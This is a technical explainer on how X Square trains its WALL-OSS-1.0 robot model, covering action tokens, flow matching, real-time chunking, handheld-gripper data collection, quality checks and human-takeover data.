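### One loss for text, images and movement

With movement in the form of tokens, a training example becomes a single sequence. It might begin with the tokens for a camera image, continue with "pick up the cup", and end with the action tokens for the next stretch of movement. The network predicts the sequence from left to right, and the next-token loss is

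loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the correct token at position t, and p is the probability the network assigned to it given the tokens before it. The sum covers every token the network has to predict. In WALL-OSS-0.5, image tokens served only as context and did not count towards the loss. WALL-OSS-1.0 probably treats them the same way, since X Square presents generative training on video as a feature of the Gen variant.

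Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% to the four correct codes for the first piece of movement. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61, 3.00 and 4.61, an average of about 2.5. A network that gave all 2,048 codes equal probability would average 7.6. In the June paper, the backbone predicts all four codes for one piece of movement before starting the next, so it can use the general movement to narrow down the corrections. The corrections will often still be harder to predict, because they also contain the small tremors and hesitations of whoever made the recording.

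Text and answers to questions about pictures also use this formula, so X Square can combine very different tasks without giving the backbone a separate output for each. In this stage, X Square also doesn't have to balance losses of very different sizes, which it had to do for WALL-OSS-0.5. It still has to get the proportions of the different kinds of data right.

### Several lessons from one trajectory

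The first stage combines three streams of data. The vision-language stream trains the network to understand text, recognise objects and reason about where things are. The action stream trains it to predict robot movements. The Action VL stream connects the two by training it to describe movements, judge whether they are correct, and find and fix mistakes.

A recording of a robot picking up a cup used to provide one training exercise, imitating the movement, but X Square now uses it for several. For example, a recording might show the robot closing its gripper too early and knocking the cup over, after which a human operator takes control and completes the task. The table shows the kinds of exercise such a recording could provide, with invented wording.

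| Lesson | What the network receives | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | The images and "pick up the cup" | Action tokens for the operator's successful movement |
| Describe it | The images and the operator's movement | "The gripper moves to the left of the cup and closes around it" |
| Judge it | The images, the instruction and the robot's movement | "Incorrect, because the gripper closes before it reaches the cup" |
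| Correct it | The images, the instruction and the robot's movement | Action tokens for a movement that would work |

Describing a movement means turning action tokens or video into words, the reverse of the words-to-action-tokens mapping used to control a robot. Training on both tasks should make the network less likely to represent action tokens separately from language. A request such as "more slowly" or "from the other side" might then affect the movement even if no recording in the action stream was paired with those words.

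Judging and correcting require examples of failure. Ordinary demonstrations contain few, because the people making them usually know the task and X Square would have little reason to keep a failed attempt for the model to imitate. A network trained only on good demonstrations gets almost no training in recovering from mistakes, such as tipping over a cup. X Square gets many of its failure examples when human operators take over from a struggling robot.

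The extra lessons make better use of recordings that are expensive to collect, but four lessons from one recording teach the network less than four recordings would, because they all involve the same cup on the same table.

ITBear also mentions training tasks in which the model predicts movements from earlier observations and from demonstrations. Training on earlier observations could help make up for the lack of memory in WALL-OSS-0.5.

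X Square used a forerunner of Action VL to train WALL-OSS-0.5. It generated 12 million of that model's 90 million picture-and-text examples automatically from robot trajectories. In these, the model had to point to objects, estimate how much of a task was complete, or choose the next step. X Square added them after early trials in which learning action tokens substantially lowered the model's scores on questions about robot scenes. This is good evidence that some link between movement and language is necessary. The evidence for the newer tasks is weaker, because ITBear reports no trial in which X Square left out the Action VL stream.

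### Did the model keep its knowledge of pictures and text?

After the first stage, X Square tested the model on the eight tests of the VLA-VLM Benchmark Suite. It scored 79.2%, compared with 79.4% for the base model. X Square attributes the small difference to keeping text and picture data in the mix throughout training.

The result is better than one might expect from the collapse that Yu and colleagues measured. X Square's tokenizer and Action VL tasks may be the reason, since both tie movement to what the VLM has already learned. In the June experiment, changing only the tokenizer raised the score for locating objects by ten points.

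However, an average over eight tests can hide large changes in opposite directions. WALL-OSS-0.5 gained about three points on average across five tests, even though it became much worse at answering questions about everyday photographs. It also lost 5.5 points on another general test, but it got better at locating objects, gained 3.9 points on understanding robot scenes and gained 11.0 on choosing where to place an object. The overall score for WALL-OSS-1.0 could hide a similar trade. Separate scores for the eight tests would show whether the model kept its general knowledge or whether better results in robot scenes made up for losses elsewhere.

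The comparison also uses the model as it was before the second training stage, which introduces flow matching. Gradients from an untrained action expert are a known cause of damage to a VLM, so the finished model might score lower than 79.2%.

### Larger models predict movement better

X Square also tested whether action prediction improves with scale, as text prediction does. It trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and varied the amount of training computation by a factor of more than 10,000. The prediction loss on recordings kept out of training fell along a fairly steady power law as computation increased.

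A power law has the form

loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss by 11%, and 10,000 times as much would reduce it by 37%. The value of b matters a great deal for anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model, but ITBear reports only the shape of the curve.

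The largest model had 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed, so the number of tokens must also have varied by a factor of at least 100. The study therefore covers the effect of more training as well as larger models. If the curve continues, X Square can expect increasing both to improve prediction further. All the models were smaller than Nano, the 2-billion-parameter variant, so applying the result to the main products already requires some extrapolation.

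### Why a lower loss may not mean a better robot

Validation loss measures how well a model predicts what someone did in a recording. For several reasons, a model with a lower validation loss may not be better at making a robot achieve the intended result.

The loss is an average over all tokens. Most of a recording may show the arm moving through empty space, with only a few tokens covering the gripper closing on a cup. A model can therefore lower its loss by predicting the approach more accurately and still fail at the grasp. The formula in the June paper also gives all four codes equal weight, although an error in the first might send the arm towards the wrong object, while an equally probable error in the fourth might move it only slightly off course.

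The loss can also penalize a model for differences that don't matter. If some people pick up the cup from the left and others from the right, the model can't predict which side a particular recording will show. That uncertainty raises the loss even if the model could carry out both grasps perfectly.

During validation, each prediction starts from a situation in a recording. On a real robot, it starts from wherever the previous movement ended, so one mistake can lead to a situation that never occurred in training. Suppose that picking up a cup takes 20 predictions and that one bad prediction ruins the attempt. Raising the share of good predictions from 97% to 99% would then raise the robot's success rate from 54% to 82%, but the average loss might barely change, since only one prediction in fifty has improved.

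X Square's earlier experiments show that a low loss can be misleading. A version of WALL-OSS-0.5 trained without action tokens ended with about as low a flow-matching loss as the full version, but did much worse on the robot. The scaling study used a different kind of loss, so the same gap may not appear there.

Losses from different tokenizers are not comparable either. A tokenizer with only ten codes would make prediction easy but would leave out most of the movement. To connect the scaling study to success on robot tasks, X Square would have to run the models of different sizes on the same tasks and check whether success rises as the loss falls.

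### Does introducing movement early make the difference?

Native pretraining is meant to teach a network about movement before its understanding of the world becomes fixed. But WALL-OSS-1.0 also appears to have started from a network that already understood text and images, since the test of retained knowledge compares it with a "base model" whose abilities X Square wanted to preserve. If so, X Square introduced movement at the start of its own training, after the base model had formed much of its understanding of the world.

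WALL-OSS-0.5 also started from a VLM and then learned from movement, text and images together. WALL-OSS-1.0 has more data, an improved tokenizer, the Action VL tasks and a separate stage for flow matching. Any of these could explain its better results, so comparing the two versions can't show that early movement data was the cause.

An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the method and leaves the rest alone, could answer the question, but ITBear's account of the release includes none on when movement data enters training. In the closest experiment, done earlier with WALL-OSS-0.5, blocking the flow-matching gradient for most of the training lowered task progress by about seven points. Both versions learned from action tokens throughout, so the experiment tested only the timing of the flow-matching gradient. If anything, the result is evidence against saving flow matching for a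 second stage, as WALL-OSS-1.0 does. However, the delayed version had only 10,000 steps left after the gradient was unblocked, and a longer second stage might have closed the gap.

A direct test would train two copies of the same base model on the same text, images and trajectories, with the same amount of computing power. One copy would train on the trajectories from the first step, and the other only after it had finished with the text and images. Both would then go through the same second stage and attempt the same tasks on a real robot. This would be expensive with the full model, but X Square could begin with the network sizes it used in the scaling study.

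## Second training stage: producing smooth movement in real time

After the first stage, the backbone can in principle control a robot through action tokens. X Square adds a second stage because this method is imprecise and slow.

The imprecision comes from the fixed lists of codes. A decoder can only produce movements that some combination of these codes describes, and the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* calls the result too coarse for precise control. An error of a few millimetres may not matter when a robot moves a cup across a table, but it can make a charger miss its socket.

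Generating movement as tokens is slow because the backbone predicts them one at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. The June version of X-Tokenizer uses 32 tokens for 32 frames of movement, or about a second at 30 commands per second. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per pass, generating that second of movement would take 320 milliseconds. The action expert added in the second stage predicts all the frames together, as continuous numbers.

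### How the action expert uses the backbone

ITBear reports that X Square attaches the action expert to the backbone through a mixture-of-transformers (MoT) design. Both are transformers, and they run side by side with separate weights. They share the attention step, as in WALL-OSS-0.5, which gives the action expert access to the backbone's internal state in every layer.

For every item it processes, a transformer computes three vectors. The query represents the information the item needs, the key represents what the item has to offer, and the value contains the information itself. Attention compares queries with keys and combines the values accordingly:

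output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

For the action expert, Q contains its own queries, K and V contain keys and values from both networks, and d is the length of a key. The softmax function converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1. In WALL-OSS-0.5, the action expert has one position for each future frame. The position for the frame in which the gripper closes might match strongly with the part of the image that shows the cup's handle, and would then take most of its information from that part.

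With MoT, the action expert can use the backbone's own information, such as where a cup's handle is. A simpler design would give the action expert only the backbone's final output. If that output were a phrase such as "grasp the cup by the handle", the action expert would have to find the handle again without help.

X Square moved towards this design gradually. The first WALL-OSS separated only the feed-forward networks. According to Hugging Face's *WALL-OSS-Flow-0.1* page, an update to that model added separate weights for the queries, keys and values to reduce interference between the two kinds of gradient. Gradients can still reach the backbone through the shared attention step, as they did in WALL-OSS-0.5. For WALL-OSS-1.0, ITBear says the company splits the "state" stream from the "control" stream in training. That could mean it blocks the gradients, or only that the two streams have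 separate weights.

### Flow matching, step by step

Training an action expert to predict the recorded movement directly, by penalising the squared error, fails when there are several good ways to do something. If half the recordings show a gripper passing a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint, and the gripper hits the cup.

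Flow matching avoids this by starting from random noise and turning it into a movement in small steps. During training, the algorithm takes a recorded action, draws some noise and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · action

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. As t increases, x_t moves in a straight line from one to the other, at a constant velocity of

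target velocity = action − noise

The network receives x_t, t and the information from the backbone, and predicts this velocity. The loss is the squared error, averaged over many recordings, noise samples and values of t:

loss = average of ‖predicted velocity − (action − noise)‖²

On a robot there is no recorded action. The action expert starts from fresh noise at t = 0, predicts a velocity, moves a short distance in that direction and predicts again:

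x_(t+Δ) = x_t + Δ · predicted velocity

Suppose a movement consists of a single number, the noise is −0.4 and the recorded action is 0.6. The target velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. If the network predicted 0.8 during training, the loss for this example would be (0.8 − 1.0)² = 0.04. A network that predicts the velocity correctly gets from the noise to the action in five steps with Δ = 0.2:

| t | Current value | Predicted velocity | Value after the step |
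|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A single step of 1.0 would have worked just as well with only one possible action, but small steps are necessary when there are several. Suppose half the recordings pass the cup on the left, at −0.6, and half on the right, at 0.6. At t = 0 the input is pure noise and doesn't indicate which side to take, so the best prediction points towards the average, 0. If the robot's action were generated in one big step, it would end there and the robot would hit the cup.

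With five steps, the network can correct its course. If the noise is drawn from a standard normal distribution, a perfectly trained network that starts at −0.4 moves to −0.32, −0.25 and −0.20 in the first three steps. By then a value below zero is fairly good evidence that the movement belongs on the left, so the velocity changes direction and the last two steps lead to −0.23 and −0.59. If the network started at 0.4, it would pass the cup on the right.

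In practice, a movement has many more numbers. WALL-OSS-0.5 predicts one second at a time, so at 30 frames per second a chunk would contain 30 × 26 = 780 numbers. The model adjusts all of them in each of its ten steps. X Square gave noisy examples more weight in the loss and also made them more common in training, by drawing t from a distribution that made the average example about 60% noise.

### Encoding the scene once for several tasks

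Most of the computation goes into the backbone, which has to process hundreds of image tokens before the action expert can begin. Its keys and values for the scene don't depend on the noise in the movement, so the robot's computer can calculate them once per chunk and reuse them at every flow matching step. For π0, calculating them took 46 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

According to ITBear, X Square similarly has several action-training tasks share one encoding of the images and instruction during training. The tasks could, for example, use the same recorded movement with different amounts of noise.

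Suppose encoding the scene takes 20 units of computation and each action task takes one. Training four tasks separately would take 4 × (20 + 1) = 84 units, while training them with a shared encoding would take 20 + 4 = 24, or 71% less. If gradients from the action expert reach the backbone, the training algorithm can add them up across all four tasks and send the sum back through the backbone once, which reduces the backward pass's computation by a similar share.

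This saves the most computation when the backbone is much bigger than the action expert, as it was in WALL-OSS-0.5. As with taking several training examples from one recording, the backbone gets less variety than it would from separate scenes. This affects the action expert less, since it must train on many noise levels anyway. The tasks also have to stay separate within the attention step, or the network could copy the answer to one from a less noisy version in another.

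### Why chunks need joining

Pauses between chunks slow a robot down and make its motion different from the motion in the training data. If the computer starts on the next chunk before the current one ends, the arm can keep moving, but the two chunks may not join smoothly.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. The old action chunk takes the arm over the obstacle, and the new one takes it under. Either chunk works alone, but switching between them midway makes the arm jerk violently, and averaging them can send it straight into the obstacle.

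Real-time chunking (RTC) makes the new chunk continue from the old one. The robot carries out commands from the old chunk while the network computes the new one, so the new chunk can't change those commands. RTC fixes them as the start of the new chunk and has the network fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

For example, if a controller sends 30 commands per second, the interval between commands is 33.3 milliseconds. If the network takes 60 milliseconds per chunk, the delay lasts 60 / 33.3 = 1.8 intervals.

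| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The robot starts command 10 from the old chunk. The cameras supply new images, and the network starts on a chunk that begins with command 11. |
| 33 ms | The robot starts command 11 from the old chunk. |
| 60 ms | The new chunk is ready. |
| 67 ms | The robot starts command 12 from the new chunk. |

Command 11 is committed, so the new chunk must contain it unchanged. The network can change command 12 and everything after it. But the new chunk arrives only 7 milliseconds before the robot needs it, and a slightly longer delay would commit command 12 as well. The RTC software therefore plans for the longest of several recent delays.

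### How the old chunk constrains the new one

RTC works during generation and needs no extra training. At each step of flow matching, it estimates the finished chunk from the current mixture:

estimated chunk = x_t + (1 − t) · predicted velocity

It compares this estimate with the old chunk and adjusts the velocity to reduce the difference:

adjusted velocity = predicted velocity + k · Jᵀ · W · (old chunk − estimated chunk)

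J describes how the estimate changes when x_t changes, and k sets the strength of the correction. Black and colleagues had to cap k because generation became unstable with the few steps that robots use.

W contains a weight for each command. Committed commands have a weight of 1. Commands beyond the end of the old chunk have a weight of 0, since there is nothing to compare them with. In between, the weights fall gradually, because the new images may justify changing the later part of the plan. For example, in a chunk of 16 commands with four committed and five beyond the end of the old chunk, the seven in between have weights that fall from 0.71 to 0.01. These intermediate weights matter most when the delay is short, because with only one or two committed commands, the network might match them and then immediately switch to a different plan.

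RTC is limited by the network's speed because the old chunk must last until the new one is ready. A very slow network therefore needs longer chunks, and the robot acts on older images.

### How well RTC works

Black and colleagues, from Physical Intelligence and the University of California, Berkeley, tested RTC with π0.5 on six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. They ran 480 attempts, about 28 hours of robot time, and added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds to some of them.

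RTC completed more work per minute than the other methods at every delay, although the lead was statistically significant only with the added delays. Its performance didn't decline even at a total delay of more than 300 milliseconds. When the robot stopped between chunks, it became steadily slower as the delay grew. Averaging old and new chunks failed completely with the added delays, because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

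RTC still helped when the team subtracted pauses from the robot's time, so it must have reduced mistakes as well as waiting. The difference was clearest with the candle, where the robot couldn't retry after a failed strike. The team ran only ten attempts for each combination of task, method and delay, but the general pattern held across tasks. Since RTC also works with π0.5, it gives WALL-OSS-1.0 no inherent advantage over that model.

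The corrections raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds per chunk, which is awkward for a method meant to deal with delay. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved the work into training. They gave the network the first few commands of each recorded chunk without noise and measured the loss only on the rest. They varied the number of noise-free commands so that the network learned to handle different delays.

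On a newer model, π0.6, the total delay was 108 milliseconds with the trained version and 135 with the original, and the robot made espresso and built cardboard boxes about equally well with both. In simulation, the trained version did better with delays of two or more commands and very slightly worse with shorter ones. It holds only the committed commands fixed and ignores the rest of the old chunk. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a softer constraint on the commands that follow, and the developer can choose how many it covers.

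ITBear reports that WALL-OSS-1.0 conditions its prediction of the next chunk on commands that are still being carried out. This description fits either version. At 30 commands per second and a delay of 60 milliseconds, the choice between them would probably make little difference to movement quality, but the trained version would still save computing time.

### How X Square made the model faster

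ITBear reports that kernel optimisation and quantization made the model more than four times as fast. If 爱范儿's figure of under 60 milliseconds per prediction includes these optimisations, the unoptimised model could need around 240 milliseconds. In the illustration above, the robot would then have seven committed commands instead of one, and a cup sliding at 20 centimetres per second would move almost 5 centimetres before the new chunk was ready, compared with 1.2 centimetres at 60 milliseconds.

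A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Kernels matter a lot for flow matching because each step involves many short calculations. In the work on WALL-OSS-0.5, the GPU finished these calculations faster than the computer's main processor could start new ones, so the GPU was idle much of the time. X Square recorded the whole step as a single unit that the GPU can replay without waiting for the main processor to start each calculation. It also combined small operations so that intermediate results stay in the GPU's fastest memory, which made those operations two to ten times as fast.

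Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8, for example, halves the data the GPU has to fetch from memory. The rounding introduces small errors, which could cause a robot to misplace its grasps slightly. A fair test would therefore compare success rates as well as speeds before and after quantization.

The new model may not be much faster than the previous one. On one RTX 5090 graphics card, WALL-OSS-0.5 took about 48 milliseconds per prediction (21 per second) with three 224 × 224-pixel camera images, and about 67 milliseconds (15 per second) with three 448 × 448 images. The new figure falls between the two. X Square had also already reported a fourfold speed-up for WALL-OSS-0.5 over an unoptimised version, without mentioning quantization, so the newer speed-up may include much of the same work. Faster predictions also reduce costs, since they help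 one GPU serve several robots.

Using the model through WALL-API-1.0 adds network delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) counts communication as part of the inference delay because the robot can't use a chunk of commands until it arrives. Even a good wired connection added 13 milliseconds for π0. A distant server could easily add more than the model's own computing time, and RTC would then matter more than any further work on the kernels.

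### The AR variant: movement without an action expert

According to ITBear, the AR variant has no action expert, and a high-fidelity tokenizer decodes the backbone's action tokens directly into robot commands. Like flow matching, this avoids the averaging problem, because once the first token commits the gripper to passing the cup on the left, the network predicts the remaining tokens to match.

| | With an action expert | AR variant |
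|---|---|---|
| Output | Continuous numbers for the whole chunk | Tokens, one after another |
| Work per chunk | One pass through the backbone, then several through the smaller action expert | One backbone pass for each new token, if it predicts them singly |
| Limit on precision | How well the action expert learned the movement | The same kind of learning error, plus the tokenizer's rounding |
| Training | A second network and a second kind of loss | One network and next-token prediction |

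The AR variant is simpler to train, and it avoids the risk that gradients from an untrained action expert will damage the backbone. It can also use many existing techniques for making language models faster. But a more accurate tokenizer usually needs more tokens or longer lists of codes, which makes prediction slower or harder. The action expert can add precision without lengthening the sequence.

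ITBear says that AR also works with real-time chunking (RTC), so the robot can keep moving during the slower generation. The original RTC method can't be applied directly because it makes small adjustments to continuous values, and tokens are discrete. The simplest alternative is to put the committed movement at the start of the sequence and have the network continue it, as a language model continues a sentence. This may be less exact with tokens. In the June version of X-Tokenizer, each group of four codes covers about four frames, or 133 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, so the software might have to commit a whole group when only one command was due.

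RTC keeps movement smooth despite the delay but does not remove the delay. If AR took the 320 milliseconds in the earlier example, the arm could move smoothly but would respond late to a cup that someone had nudged. The delay matters less for slow work with stationary objects. 爱范儿 gives the 60-millisecond figure for the design with an action expert, and ITBear reports no separate speed or success rate for AR, so it is hard to say how much X Square has narrowed the gap.

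X Square's scaling study, in which larger models predicted action tokens better, applies more directly to AR because AR turns those predictions into the robot's movements. In the full model, a better backbone helps only to the extent that the action expert can use it.

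## Where the training data comes from

Both training stages need recordings of movement, which are far harder to collect than text. ITBear reports that X Square trained WALL-OSS-1.0 on hundreds of thousands of hours of manipulation, divided into tens of millions of trajectories, though the Chinese phrase, 上千万, could mean as few as ten million. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* reports over one million for the previous model, so the number of trajectories has grown roughly tenfold or more.

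These totals are rough. They appear in a copy of 爱范儿's article from the afternoon of the release, but not in the version on 爱范儿's own site, which was revised about half an hour later. They are at least consistent with each other, because 300,000 hours split into ten million trajectories would average 108 seconds each, a plausible length for a household task.

ITBear also mentions dozens of types of task and setting and more than a hundred types of object. These categories must be broad, since a single kitchen could hold a hundred types of object if whisks and ladles counted separately. The counts therefore don't help much in judging how far a test task is from the training data.

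The largest share of the recordings comes from people using UMI devices, handheld grippers with cameras that record manipulation without a robot. Others come from teleoperation, where a person controls a robot remotely. X Square also used public datasets and recordings of human takeovers, in which a person steps in after a robot gets stuck. ITBear gives no percentages for the four sources.

UMI devices require less labour than teleoperation, which is one reason to prefer them. Recording 300,000 hours would take 150 people a year at 2,000 hours each, even without pauses between attempts. With teleoperation, each person would also need a robot and would work more slowly. In *XRZero-G0*, X Square's study of its own UMI-style system, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) timed both methods. Simple tasks took an average of 35 seconds when operators steered a robot by moving a second set of arms, and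 15 seconds with handheld grippers. Hard tasks took 120 and 70 seconds, so the grippers' proportional advantage was smaller.

### From a hand movement to robot data

If a person works with the same kind of gripper as a robot, the robot can try to move its own gripper along the same path. With XRZero-G0, recording someone picking up a cup goes roughly like this:

1. The person puts on a virtual reality headset and a backpack computer and takes a gripper in each hand. Each gripper has a VR controller attached, which the system can locate to within about 4 millimetres.
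2. Cameras at the head and on both wrists film the job at 30 frames per second.
3. The system records the position and rotation of each gripper as six numbers, three for each.
4. The backpack computer matches the movements, the video and the instruction in time.
5. Software maps the path onto a particular robot and calculates the joint angles that the robot would need to follow it.

The change from one position to the next gives the model a movement to imitate. If the gripper is 31.0 centimetres from the cup in one frame and 30.6 in the next, it has moved 0.4 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, or 12 centimetres per second.

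Earlier UMI devices worked out their position from their own camera images, which goes wrong in front of a blank wall or when the surroundings move. Wang and colleagues put the original UMI's accuracy at about 10 millimetres, which may be enough for handling a cup but not for plugging in a charger. They also spaced the operator's two grippers to match the distance between the robot's arms, and built one gripper for quick grasps and another for fine work.

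X Square has since open-sourced XRZero-G0, as Robotics and Automation News reported in June. The study's dataset contains about 2,000 hours of recordings across 3,000 tasks. That is at most about 1% of the WALL-OSS-1.0 corpus, so the company must have gathered most of the new model's UMI recordings elsewhere or later.

### What a handheld gripper misses

The camera on the person's wrist records much the same view as a camera on a robot's wrist would, such as a gripper approaching a cup. The head camera's view is less similar because it shows human arms and moves whenever the person bends down or looks around, while many robots have a camera at a fixed height.

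Wang and colleagues argue that this variation can be useful. They used 2,000 recordings made without a robot to train the first WALL-OSS to arrange flowers. It succeeded 70% of the time with the robot at a height of 40 centimetres and 60% at 45 centimetres, a height it had not trained on. A model trained on only one camera height might have done worse, but the result covers a single task and a five-centimetre difference in height.

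The recordings also contain no information about a robot's joints. A person can twist a wrist or reach around a cupboard door in ways a robot arm can't copy. Even when the arm can reach every point on the path, motor delay and joint friction may make it arrive late or stop slightly short.

Force is harder to recover. A person squeezing a cup can feel through the device how hard they are gripping, but the gripper's position is almost the same whether they squeeze gently or hard. Other groups have added force sensors to the fingertips of UMI devices. The XRZero-G0 paper lists touch among the signals its system can record, but it also names tactile sensing as future work. The training data it describes consist of images, instructions and gripper positions.

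Wang Hao, X Square's chief technology officer, has said that robot data should cover force, touch and the robot's state as well as its path, according to 雷峰网's *Astra 冲击下具身需要什么数据？*. He dismissed the goal of simply collecting ten million hours of data. By his standard, the largest source of data for WALL-OSS-1.0 is incomplete, so the smaller sources that involve real robots matter more than their share of the hours suggests.

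### How much robot data is still necessary

Wang and colleagues tested whether robot-free recordings could replace most teleoperated ones, which they estimated cost about 20 times as much. They trained models on three mixtures of the two for five tasks. The last column gives the cost of each mixture, with one teleoperated recording as the unit.

| Mixture | Robot recordings | Robot-free recordings | Cost |
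|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Robot-free recordings added | 500 | 500 | 525 |
| Robot-free recordings substituted | 50 | 500 | 75 |

Adding 500 robot-free recordings raised WALL-OSS's success rate at putting a flower in a vase from 50% to 75%, for 5% more money. This also doubled the number of recordings the model trained on, so another 500 robot recordings might have helped as much or more, but at far greater expense.

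The substituted mixture matched the robot-only one on two of the tasks, with 87.5% for folding a towel and 75% for picking bananas, and matched it or came close on the others. The twentyfold cost reduction in the paper's summary applies only to a single recording. The whole mixture still includes 50 robot recordings, so by the same estimate it costs 75 units instead of 500, a reduction by a factor of between six and seven.

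It is also unclear what the 50 robot recordings contributed. Wang and colleagues call them an anchor that adapts the model to the robot's delays, friction and joint limits. But in a separate test, 500 robot-free recordings alone also gave WALL-OSS a 75% success rate at grasping a banana. If the two banana tasks were the same, the robot recordings did not raise the success rate on that task. The study also did not train a model on the 50 robot recordings alone, which would have shown how much the other 500 contributed. The tests probably had few attempts, since 87.5% could be seven successes in eight.

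All the models in the study had trained on robot data before training on these recordings. The results are therefore about adapting a pretrained model to a task, and X Square can't use them to determine how much robot data it needs in pretraining.

Simulated robots would be cheaper still, but X Square found them a poor substitute for real ones. Gan Ruyi, who leads its work on algorithms, told 雷峰网 that a model trained on 100,000 simulated trajectories was about as good as one trained on 1,000 from real robots. The model easily learned the simulator's patterns. X Square therefore uses simulation mostly after pretraining.

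### Removing bad recordings

A video of someone picking up a cup can look fine while the recorded path is useless. X Square runs more than 20 automatic checks on its recordings, and ITBear names several of them:

- Reachability: the software looks for joint angles that would put the robot's gripper in each recorded position. If a person takes a cup from a high shelf, a short arm may have no solution, so the result depends on which robot the software assumes.
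- Smoothness and jitter: an error of 4 millimetres in a single frame looks like a jump at 12 centimetres per second, followed by another one back. A model trained on many such errors might learn to tremble.
- Continuity: if the tracking system loses a gripper behind a cupboard door and finds it again 10 centimetres away in the next frame, the gripper appears to have moved at 3 metres per second.
- Pose accuracy: the recorded position and rotation have to be close to the true ones. A path can be perfectly smooth and still be two centimetres too far to the left throughout.

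爱范儿 adds image quality to the list. People often move faster than a robot can, which blurs the picture.

The XRZero-G0 study describes an earlier version of this process in more detail. Its software discarded blurred frames and thinned out stretches without movement, since a model could otherwise learn to wait. It also removed movements that would make the robot's arms collide with each other. The team then replayed a random sample on a real robot, without a model, to check whether the recorded path would complete the task. Up to 85% of the data passed. ITBear gives no such figure for WALL-OSS-1.0.

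The replay is a demanding test of the path because the robot can't correct anything on the way. But it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that robot-free data are functionally equivalent to teleoperated data. A successful replay shows that a robot can follow the movement when the cup is exactly where it was in the recording, but not that a model can learn from the accompanying images how to adjust when the cup is somewhere else.

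Automatic checks can't detect whether the recorded situation is realistic either. Peng Xianming, an AI specialist at the technology arm of the delivery company SF, told 雷峰网 about a foreign robotics company that had released more than a thousand hours of parcel-sorting demonstrations. The robot worked quickly and steadily, but the boxes were empty, the labels were plain and someone had laid everything out neatly. Recordings like these could pass every check for smoothness, yet a model could learn little from them about a real sorting line.

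### Four labels for every movement

After the checks, X Square labels each trajectory at four levels: task, subtask, action and motion segment. In 爱范儿's example, picking up a cup is one level below clearing a table. Software splits the recording into parts and describes the movement, and the descriptions are then compared with the video.

The table shows how the first eight seconds of such a trajectory might look. The times and most of the wording are invented.

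| Time | Task | Subtask | Action | Motion segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | Clear the table | Pick up the cup | Grasp the cup | Move the open gripper to the handle |
| 2–3 s | Clear the table | Pick up the cup | Grasp the cup | Close the gripper around the handle |
| 3–4 s | Clear the table | Pick up the cup | Lift the cup | Raise the gripper 10 cm |
| 4–6 s | Clear the table | Put the cup on the tray | Carry the cup | Move the gripper right until it is above the tray |
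| 6–7 s | Clear the table | Put the cup on the tray | Set the cup down | Lower the gripper until the cup touches the tray |
| 7–8 s | Clear the table | Put the cup on the tray | Set the cup down | Open the gripper and back away |

The same second of movement can now serve as an example of four different instructions. At the start of the recording, "clear the table" could equally mean reaching for the cup or the waste paper beside it, so the model has to choose from what it sees, whereas "close the gripper around the handle" leaves it almost no choice. Training on all four levels should help the model follow both broad and detailed instructions, and it lets a separate planning system decide how much detail to give.

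The lower levels should also make it easier to reuse parts of a recording. Closing a gripper around a handle is much the same movement whether the task is clearing a table or pouring tea. If the only label were "clear the table", the model would have to learn that similarity without help from the labels.

The first WALL-OSS had subtask labels for only 1% of its fine-tuning data, so labelling every trajectory is a considerable expansion. The labelling also depends heavily on the software that splits the trajectories. If a label begins half a second too early, "close the gripper" covers part of the approach, and a robot that learned from many such examples might close its gripper before reaching the cup.

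### Collecting data where the model fails

X Square uses human takeovers to collect the examples of failure and recovery that ordinary demonstrations mostly lack. An AI agent, a separate system that supervises the robots, runs the process:

1. The agent evaluates the model and looks for the limit of its ability.
2. It gives a robot a task near that limit, and the robot attempts it alone.
3. If the robot succeeds, it carries on. If it stalls or fails, the agent calls a human operator.
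4. The operator takes control, completes the current subtask and hands control back to the model.
5. The system stores the correction. If the mistake is reversible, it can go back to the situation before the mistake and record the robot's attempt and the person's correction separately.
6. The recordings go through the quality checks and into the training data. X Square retrains the model, and the agent begins looking for its new limit.

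Choosing tasks near the limit of what the model can do makes good use of the operators' time. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, 100 attempts produce only about five corrections, compared with about fifty at a 50% success rate. If the model almost always fails, the operator does the whole task and could have recorded it faster with a UMI device.

Storing the mistake and the correction from the same starting point is especially useful for the first training stage, where the model learns to judge and correct movements. The table, the cup and the camera position are the same in both recordings, so the difference between the two movements is easy to see. This works only for mistakes that someone can undo, such as a cup sliding a few centimetres, and not for spilled coffee.

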